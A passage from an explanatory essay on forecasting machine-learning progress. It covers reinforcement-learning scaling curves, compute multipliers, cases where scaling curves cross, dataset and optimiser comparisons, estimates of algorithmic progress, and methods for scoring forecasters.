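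The number of attempts matters in both training and testing. In training, Khatri and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each problem, and found that anything from 8 to 32 made little difference if the total number of attempts per step stayed the same. In testing, pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found that training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the untrained model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%. A forecast of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets.

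Thinking time is the number of tokens a model writes before its final answer. A company can increase it without any new training, but pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare spending compute on thinking time with spending it on reinforcement learning. An improvement that took 100 times as much compute for thinking typically took 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that companies could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning only because they started with so little of it, and that further increases will soon be impractical.

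Scaling up reinforcement learning by a given factor adds more to total training compute when it starts from a larger share. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Ten times as much would have increased the model's total training compute by about a third, and a hundred times as much would have more than quadrupled it.

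Ord's ratio comes from one company's models and could change with a better training recipe. The two uses of compute also interact, because reinforcement learning teaches the model to use a long train of thought. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but was heading for a higher final score.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

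The training signal is weakest when a model's pass rate on a problem is near zero or 100%. The algorithm learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the average for the same problem, so it learns nothing from a set of 16 attempts that all fail or all succeed. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces a mix of successes and failures in only about 15% of sets of 16. The same is true at 99%, while at 50% almost every set is mixed. So progress on a problem tends to start slowly, speed up and slow down again.

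Khatri and colleagues fit the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

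A power law for the same data would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. It also has a ceiling, but it falls toward negative infinity as C approaches zero, so it can describe only the later part of a run. When C is much larger than C_mid, the two formulas are nearly identical.

The ceiling matters most when a company plans to use a lot of compute. In this invented example, two recipes both start at 20% and have a B of 1.5. Recipe P has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Q has a ceiling of 65% but needs 6,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain.

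| GPU-hours | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| 4,000 | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| 16,000 | 48.7% | 56.6% |
| 64,000 | 49.8% | 63.7% |

A company with 4,000 GPU-hours should choose P, and one with 64,000 should choose Q. Increasing P's compute from 16,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours would add about one point. If the two recipes had the same ceiling, P would only save compute, and the company could match its results by training Q for longer. But P has a lower ceiling, so no amount of extra compute would bring it up to Q's.

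### The 100,000-hour run

The study by Khatri and colleagues, much of it done at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its longest run. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 others to test it. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate over 16 attempts at each test problem. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the rest. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the score rises too abruptly there to follow the curve.

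The S-curve's fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 100%. When the researchers started both fits at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74% and the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. The comparison slightly favours the S-curve, because the program that fitted it tried only ceilings between 45% and 80% and so could not have returned 100%. But 64.5% is well inside that range, and the estimate's stability is good evidence for the S-curve.

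The forecast also worked for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The researchers fitted a curve to data from the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the run to 45,000.

Khatri and colleagues repeated the same recipe three times and got fitted ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they treat two points as the margin of error. That margin is small enough to separate P from Q in the example, but too large to judge whether Q should continue beyond 64,000 GPU-hours, because Q has only 1.3 points left to gain.

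The researchers also chose a recipe that would scale predictably, after seeing other recipes fail. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its attempts were running past the length limit. An S-curve fitted before that point would not have predicted the instability.

The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes forecasting easier. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising while scores on the test problems kept improving. A company that tracked only its own test problems would have kept paying for training that no longer improved scores on outside benchmarks.

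### Does the curve bend?

Several 2026 studies describe a simpler pattern, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Microsoft AI (2026) says it optimised the reinforcement learning behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. Cheng and colleagues cite a similar Meta report on the training scores of its Muse Spark model.

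These reports are consistent with the S-curve, because its middle section is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But extending that line past the middle section overestimates later gains. Recipe Q gained 20.7 points between 4,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, so a straight line would predict 77.3% at 64,000, almost 14 points too high. Steady gains in a launch report are also weak evidence about how well gains can be forecast, since a company has little reason to publish the runs that flattened out.

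To compare the two formulas, Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and then extended the training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, so the quality of the fit was no basis for choosing between them.

Whether the straight line or the S-curve forecast better depended on the training problems. With 48,000 mathematics problems, the later scores stayed closer to the straight line. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems, progress levelled off and the S-curve predicted the average score better. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable in both cases, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable. Averages over several benchmarks were steadier than individual scores, as they are in forecasts from pretraining.

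Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas work. In their model, reinforcement learning shifts probability from invalid ways of solving a problem to valid ones. Over a limited range of that probability, either formula stays close to the true path, with an error that grows at most as the square of the range's width. This supports short extrapolations, but gives much less support to a ceiling estimated early in a run, because the ceiling lies outside the range where the approximation holds.

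The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the starting model. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. So a company can't apply a ceiling measured on a small model to a large one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how model size and pretraining data affect the returns to reinforcement learning. The paper describes this question as open because researchers have mostly studied pretraining and reinforcement learning separately.

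### METR's explanation for the gap between loss and ability

The losses OpenAI published for its models began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch's nor METR's capability index started rising faster at the same time. To explain this, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises their explanation.

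Loss measures only how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. On a benchmark, the model can write thousands of tokens of its own, including failed attempts and corrections, and both indices allow this. Suppose better prediction adds 2 points to a company's score one year and 8 the next, while better use of tokens adds 12 and then 6. The score rises by 14 in both years, but the loss falls much faster in the second.

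The hypothesis fits the scores of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 well. It is weaker for 2026 because it requires a coincidence, with progress in using tokens slowing just as progress in prediction speeds up. A company might cause this by moving researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but that is speculation. Alternatively, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, better code in the training data could have lowered the loss without helping as much on other tasks.

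METR describes notes of this kind as unfinished research that gets less review than its reports, and this one does not necessarily represent its view. The idea would be fairly easy to test by scoring the same models with a strict limit on output. If it is right, scores under the limit should follow the loss more closely, and should have started rising faster in 2026.

### Compared with pretraining

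Forecasts of reinforcement learning are much less mature, mainly because they look a much shorter distance ahead.

| Forecast | Evidence used | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's Delphi, pretraining loss | separate, smaller runs | about 300 times | within 0.2% |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | first half of the same run | 2 times | ceiling of 64.5%, against about 65% |
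| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | first 16,000 GPU-hours of the same run | 2.8 times | close match |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | first 200 steps of the same run | nearly 2 times | good for mathematics, less reliable for programming and planning |

Unlike OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, the forecasts in the lower three rows depend on results from the early part of the run they predict. Khatri and colleagues had used half of their longest run's compute before they could forecast its end. Such a forecast can help a company decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start it. Before starting, the company can test recipes on a smaller model and choose one that scales steadily, but it won't know what ceiling the large model will reach.

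Forecasting the performance of the finished product is harder still, because it requires forecasting the loss after pretraining, the best performance that reinforcement learning can reach from there, and the benefit of longer thinking. Only the loss has a record of accurate forecasts over large increases in compute.

The best results so far also come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so Epoch may have missed a change. For work that no program can mark, such as legal advice or a research plan, a company has to find a reliable score before it can fit a curve.

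## Telling which improvements will last at larger scale

In daily research, a team needs to know whether a new optimiser, dataset or architecture will beat the current one at full scale, and seldom needs to know the exact loss a large run will reach. The team can forecast which will do better by comparing two fitted curves, but the gap between them is often smaller than the error in either. An error that shifts both curves equally doesn't affect the choice, but a small error in one slope can reverse it.

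### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. On a chart of loss against compute, it is the horizontal distance between the two curves. If the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, a change that lowers it by 3% at every scale has a multiplier of 1.84.

That multiplier stays constant because both curves have the same slope. More generally, suppose the old recipe has a reducible loss of aC^−b and the new one pC^−q. The multiplier at compute C is then

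M(C) = (a/p)^(1/b) × C^(q/b − 1).

If q equals b, one careful test at any size is enough to find M. If q is larger than b, M grows with compute. If q is smaller, M shrinks with compute and eventually drops below 1, which means the new recipe is worse than the old one.

A single published multiplier therefore describes one point on the curves. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares optimisers at a loss of 2.635. To reach that loss, AdamW, the standard version of Adam, needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of weights together, and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon. The error ranges are narrow (1.94 to 2.11 for the 2.01 figure), but they apply only at that loss, and the fit assumes an irreducible loss of zero.

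### Two curves that cross

In this invented example, a company's current recipe, B, has a reducible loss of 0.97·x^−0.045, where x is compute relative to the smallest run. A new recipe, A, has a reducible loss of x^−0.050.

| Compute (x) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Compute B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.51 times |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.66 times |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.85 times |
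| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 1.09 times |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 1.41 times |

B is better until x reaches about 440, after which A is better. If the ladder stops at x = 100 and the team goes by the largest runs, it will reject A. At x = 10,000, B needs about 1.4 times as much compute as A, so using B to match a $300 million run of A would cost more than $120 million extra.

A team that fitted both curves and extended them would predict the crossing correctly if it had the slopes exactly right. But suppose it estimates A's slope as 0.049 and B's as 0.046, an error of 0.001 in each. The predicted crossing then moves from 440 to about 26,000, and B again looks like the better choice at 10,000. If both errors go the other way, the predicted crossing is at 78, inside the ladder.

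Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose the team trains five models with each recipe, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, and measures each reducible loss with a random error whose standard deviation is 1%. Extending the fitted lines to 10,000 picks the wrong winner 29% of the time, or 13% if the noise is half as large. Comparing only the largest run of each recipe picks the wrong winner 70% of the time. Halving the noise raises that to 85%, because it makes B's temporary lead easier to see.

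Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, suggest a safeguard. They divide one error by the other at each scale and fit a power law to the ratio, whose exponent is the difference between the two slopes. They interpret that exponent only if a bootstrap test finds it statistically significant. They mainly used the method to compare kinds of test text, and they found real crossings. With one training dataset, models started worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English and became better at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In the example with 1% noise, the difference in slope would fail such a test about three times in four, and the team would then know that it had no basis for choosing.

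### Choosing between datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small training runs correctly predict which data will produce better large models. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better small models also gave better billion-parameter models, judged by average score on ten benchmarks. Predictions based on models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The billion-parameter models used roughly 44 times as much compute.

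Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several sizes did no better than a ranking at one size for the same compute. Noise in the fitted slopes is a likely reason, since extending a curve magnifies it. A ranking at one size misses every case where two trends cross at a larger size, so its success rate of 80% suggests that crossings were fairly uncommon over this range. Magnusson and colleagues nevertheless saw the trends cross often, and found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. At a billion parameters, scores for the same data had a standard deviation of up to two points across random seeds.

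The 80% figure counts every mistake equally. Most mistakes probably involve collections of nearly equal quality, where the wrong choice does little harm. But a company that already has good data mostly chooses between such collections, so its success rate could be below 80%.

The accuracy of these predictions also depends on how the small models are scored. On two programming benchmarks, counting the small models' correct answers predicted the winner at larger scale barely better than chance. Using the probability the models gave to the correct answer raised the success rate to about 80%, but the same change did not help on two common mathematics benchmarks.

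DataDecide used one rule to choose the settings for every training run, whatever the data. In a company, a data team often chooses the text and a training team then tunes the settings to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this tuning can undo the data team's conclusions. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

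Wang and colleagues address this by training the small models with a very low learning rate. When the steps are tiny, progress depends almost entirely on whether the training text pushes the parameters in the same direction as the test text would. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters and can reverse the ranking of datasets. They ranked 23 datasets this way on models with 125 million parameters, and the rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with those from tuned billion-parameter models. The small models perform poorly, but they are only used to rank the data. The largest target model had only eight times as many parameters as the small ones, so the method is untested across the larger differences in size that companies need it to cover.

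Other rankings change because of scale itself. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions of the same 670 million tokens. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. It gave the best results only with models of at least 330 million parameters and many passes through the text. For models with 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions seemed likely to stay ahead however long training lasted. A team that tested only models of that size would have had clear, repeatable evidence for filtering that did not hold for the larger models.

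Mohri and colleagues also forecast that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is more than ten thousand times the compute most Claude models of 2026 used, so the forecast favours filtering for current runs. It also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

More often, the best filter changes gradually. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of text to keep grew with compute C, as C^0.25 for one collection and C^0.14 for another. Under the fitted rules, the best share at 10²³ FLOP is the top 30% of the first collection and the top 10% of the second. So the strictness of the filter, like the learning rate, has to change with compute. The best amount of repetition can shift even faster. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales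 in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating Wikipedia-derived text 36 times beat 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 was clearly better at 80 million.

### Optimisers whose advantage shrank

Developers of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims by tuning eleven optimisers separately, including AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

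Wen, Hall and colleagues found that no rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and that the best rivals' speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They fitted AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens at each model size, then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival's loss. From a further fit to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

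Later work suggests that unsuitable settings caused much of the apparent decline, at larger scale, in the advantage of optimisers such as Muon over AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* reports that Muon and two similar optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay followed suitable rules. With unsuitable rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

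In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the optimiser to hold the overall size of each main weight matrix constant, as Marin's AdamH does. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.04 below AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. The predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters may still be right for ordinary Muon, but it poorly predicted how the modified version would perform.

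A much smaller experiment shows how tuning can reverse the apparent trend. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, studied a change to Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the change had a multiplier of 1.52 on the smallest models, and its advantage in loss shrank as the models grew. When Xin tuned each version separately, the multiplier was only 1.03, but the advantage grew with model size. The evidence for that growth is weak, because the largest models had only 15 million active parameters and all but the smallest size had one seed per setting. The warning about untuned baselines has better support, because Wen, Hall and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models.

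The result also depends on whether a team measures data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison on equal amounts of data, but AdamW led on language when measured by training time. Muon's own calculations took over half of that time in the reference software. Better software can reduce this overhead to under 10%, according to work that Wen and colleagues cite, so the ranking by time may not apply to a company with good engineers.

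### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from improvements that grow with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of a widely used estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, treated changes in slope as negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by testing past improvements again on small models.

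Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2. The LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one token after another, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer with all its modern components. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so a company cannot calculate its total progress by multiplying the results of separate experiments.

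The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from a multiplier of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. Extrapolation gives a multiplier of about 77 at the compute typical of 2017. The other components' multipliers were much the same at every scale tested. Extending the estimates to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and from Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

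The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the total depends heavily on the LSTM's slope, which researchers have studied far less than the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed a constant multiplier of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two other estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. One study put the multiplier at 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other put it at 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are far apart, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

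*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past progress also favoured large scale because researchers expected more compute each year and looked for methods that would use it. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing might find more ideas that work at its existing scale than the historical record suggests.

### How fast progress appears

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several well-known estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4 a year. If the proportion of compute that an improvement saves changes with scale, any such rate depends on how much compute the comparison uses.

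Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain two ways to calculate the yearly gain from better algorithms. In the example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The first way is to estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. The second is to train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5.

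The larger figure includes the extra benefit that the new algorithms get from running at three times the compute. Compounded over five years, the two rates give gains of about 400-fold and 100-fold. If the curves cross, one method can show a gain where the other shows a loss. In the earlier example, switching from B to A has a multiplier of 1.41 at x = 10,000, which is a gain, but 0.85 at x = 100, which is a loss.

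Calculating at constant compute suits Davidson's question, which is how fast AI could improve its own algorithms if the supply of chips stayed fixed. A company planning a larger run needs the multiplier at the larger scale. Davidson guesses that companies compare models only a few months apart. If so, compute would grow little between models, and the two multipliers would be close. No company has published the figures needed to check this.

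The measured rate of improvement also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. Relative to the LSTM, efficiency improves by about 63% a year, even if nobody discovers anything new during those years. It doesn't improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because they assume a constant multiplier of 2 for that comparison.

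### Ideas dropped too early, and ideas kept too long

A research team can test many more ideas on small models than on large ones. With the compute for one run at x = 1,000, it can do ten at x = 100. Testing mostly at small scale favours both ideas that work there and lucky results. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, and measures each loss with 1% noise. The best change will typically appear to lower the loss by about 1.9%. With a slope of 0.05, that looks like a compute multiplier of nearly 1.5.

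Microsoft AI developed MAI-Thinking-1 through repeated experiments on architecture and data. According to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese reading notes on its technical report, the company kept changes whose gains held up across a series of increasingly large models, because gains in small models and rankings of data mixes may not carry over to larger ones. Most of the architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the main training used 500 to 1,000, so the method also assumes that the best design at the lower ratio stays best at the higher one. That may not hold, since Wen, Hall and colleagues found that two other optimisers overtook Muon when they trained models on much more text.

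An idea that helps only at large scale is harder to recognize from small runs. Marin's public log of experiments often has one-line conclusions, and the one for three special data sources was "No major improvement compared to control." That may well be correct, but the same line would also describe a change whose benefit appears only at larger scale. Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute was such a change. Forethought notes that it worked about as well as Kaplan's near 10²⁰ FLOP and much better at the largest scales, so a comparison near 10²⁰ FLOP would have shown little reason to switch.

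The transformer was easier to recognise because it already had a clear advantage on small models. Forethought argues that more compute makes it easier to find other ideas whose advantage grows with scale, because the advantage eventually becomes obvious even if the idea is poorly implemented. On this view, large experiments can partly substitute for research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. Companies with less compute would have to rely more on research taste.

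A team will notice when an idea that improved small models fails on a larger one, but it won't notice when it rejects an idea that would have improved the larger model. A company can estimate how often it makes the second mistake only by testing some of its rejected ideas on larger models, which takes compute it could have used on the ideas that looked best.

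## How forecasting skill can be scored

A company that uses forecasts to pick ideas or commit to a large training run needs to know how far to trust the forecaster. A forecast deserves credit if the forecaster recorded it before the result could be known, named one measure and one compute budget, gave an error range, and did better than a simple rule anyone could have applied. It should also be one of many forecasts, because a single success may be luck.

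*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as asking about unresolved questions, waiting, and then scoring the answers. Testing a method on past events is quicker, but the outcome can leak into the forecast. For forecasts by employees, a model's release date is too late a cut-off. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. During those months, some insiders already knew the answer, while an outsider could still make a real forecast.

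The simple rule is called a baseline, and a skill score compares the two errors:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error)/(baseline's error).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the baseline scores 0. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. On the refit of Hoffmann's data, a baseline which assumes that a run at 10²³ FLOP will only match the best run at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP is off by about 19%. A forecaster who is off by 2% would score 0.9 against that baseline, but so would almost anyone who extended a falling curve. A standard curve fitted by a program is a better baseline, because the score then measures what the forecaster's judgement added.

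### Accuracy, calibration and usefulness

Forecasts can be scored on accuracy, which is how close they come to the results, and on calibration, which is whether their stated uncertainty is right. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of results fall inside ranges meant to contain 80%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be of little help if the ranges are very wide.

One standard score for an 80% range is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts a loss between 2.24 and 2.26, and a second predicts a loss between 2.20 and 2.30. If the loss is 2.25, the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.10. If it is 2.27, the first scores 0.12 and the second still scores 0.10, so the wider range does better. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best average score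 by giving the range they believe.

A forecast's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. A forecaster who overestimates the loss of every training recipe by 3% will still rank them correctly and choose the best one. But if the recipes' losses are very close, a forecaster whose errors are all within half a per cent may choose the wrong recipe.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) examined all three qualities. They had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, asked five models to predict the score after each change, and then ran the changed programs. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the results shared about half of their variation. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes.

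The proper way to check a model's calibration is to measure the average change that followed when it predicted a change of a given size. In Bansal and colleagues' data, when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 unit, the average gain was 0.80, so its predictions were somewhat too large. For the other models, the average was between 0.62 and 0.72. These averages come from dividing R² by the published slope of a line fitted to predicted against actual changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimated how much the changes would matter, because that slope was below 1 (0.61 for Opus 5.5). But even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1, because part of any result is unpredictable and its predictions would therefore vary less than the results.

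To measure usefulness, they calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain. This is a theoretical estimate, calculated as the square root of R² and based on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports a direct test on five tasks. An agent that replaced many of its experiments with predictions worked six times as fast as an ordinary agent, explored 3.2 times as many solutions, and improved its standing against human contestants by 6%.

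### What an error in loss costs in compute

Forecasters usually report errors as a percentage of the loss, which makes them look small. The loss formula can convert them into compute. If parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, then for small errors

ΔC/C ≈ ΔL / [½(αA/N^α + βB/D^β)],

where ΔL is the error in loss and ΔC the extra compute that would lower the loss by that amount. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann's printed constants make the bottom of the fraction 0.037. An error of 0.2% in a loss of 1.937 is 0.0039, and dividing gives roughly 11% of the run's compute. The table applies the full formula, which larger errors require.

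| Error in Chinchilla's loss | Compute needed to make it up, printed constants | Compute needed, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.11 times | 1.15 times |
| 1% | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 4% | 12 times | 51 times |

The percentages are misleading because most of the loss is irreducible. On the refit, only 0.157 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 is reducible, so an error of 0.2% in the total loss is 2.5% of the reducible part. For a $300 million run on a similar curve, a 0.2% error, which is about what Marin's Delphi forecast achieved, would be equivalent to $33 million to $45 million of compute. An error of 1% could hide the benefit of nearly doubling the compute.

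### Why a few large runs cannot settle it

Suppose a skilled forecaster lands within an agreed margin 80% of the time and an ordinary one 50% of the time, and that one forecaster in ten is skilled. The skilled forecaster gets five out of five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the ordinary one with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%. Because ordinary forecasters are nine times as common, the chance that someone with a perfect record of five is skilled is

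(0.1 × 0.328)/(0.1 × 0.328 + 0.9 × 0.031) = 54%.

That is barely better than a coin toss. Among twenty ordinary forecasters, there is a 47% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and colleagues will remember that person.

A company would need about 18 forecasts to identify the skilled forecaster four times out of five while wrongly certifying an ordinary one at most one time in twenty. At two very large runs a year, that takes nine years. Scoring the size of each miss instead of counting hits requires fewer forecasts. About nine are enough if the skilled forecaster's errors are typically half the usual size and the company knows the usual size. Both calculations assume independent tests, but forecasts for successive runs often share a fitted curve and software, so five successes may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

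Contests between forecasters have the same problem, even with far more questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

A company can build a longer record by having forecasters register a prediction for every small run too. Small runs can also test forecasts about a recipe the company rejects, which can't be checked at full scale because the company never tries it there. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute handles this problem by asking AI forecasters about a strategy game, which researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Researchers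 can repeat a small training run in the same way. However, skill at predicting small runs may not carry over to a run a thousand times larger.

### The public record

Few outsiders have published numerical forecasts of a named model and then scored them. One of them used what was known about GPT-3 to forecast GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. The forecaster assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which gave a loss of 1.87 under Hoffmann's formula. A line fitted to the losses and scores of earlier models converted that loss to a forecast of 79.4%. OpenAI reported 86.4%.

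The forecaster called this an error of 8.1% and fairly accurate. A commenter objected that the forecast implied wrong answers to 20.6% of the questions, about 50% more errors than GPT-4 made, since GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong. Both calculations are correct, and a baseline helps to choose between them. The record before GPT-4 was 75.2%, so a forecast of no improvement would have missed by 11.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the actual forecast. The actual forecast was therefore better than the baseline but far from precise, with a skill score of 0.38.

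The predicted loss is harder to call a success, because nobody outside OpenAI could measure GPT-4's loss on comparable text. The forecaster inferred a loss of 1.85 from the MMLU score, using the same line in reverse, which partly guaranteed that the two would agree. A cross-check against OpenAI's chart was also wrong, because 1.2 bits per word was converted to 1.73 nats (the unit of loss in Hoffmann's formula) instead of 0.83. The compute estimate was about a quarter of Epoch AI's later one, and the forecaster expected a text-only model, whereas GPT-4 also accepted images.

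Surveys provide more forecasts, but those forecasts are about the best model in the field at a given date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the median answers of 421 respondents to an AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
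| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
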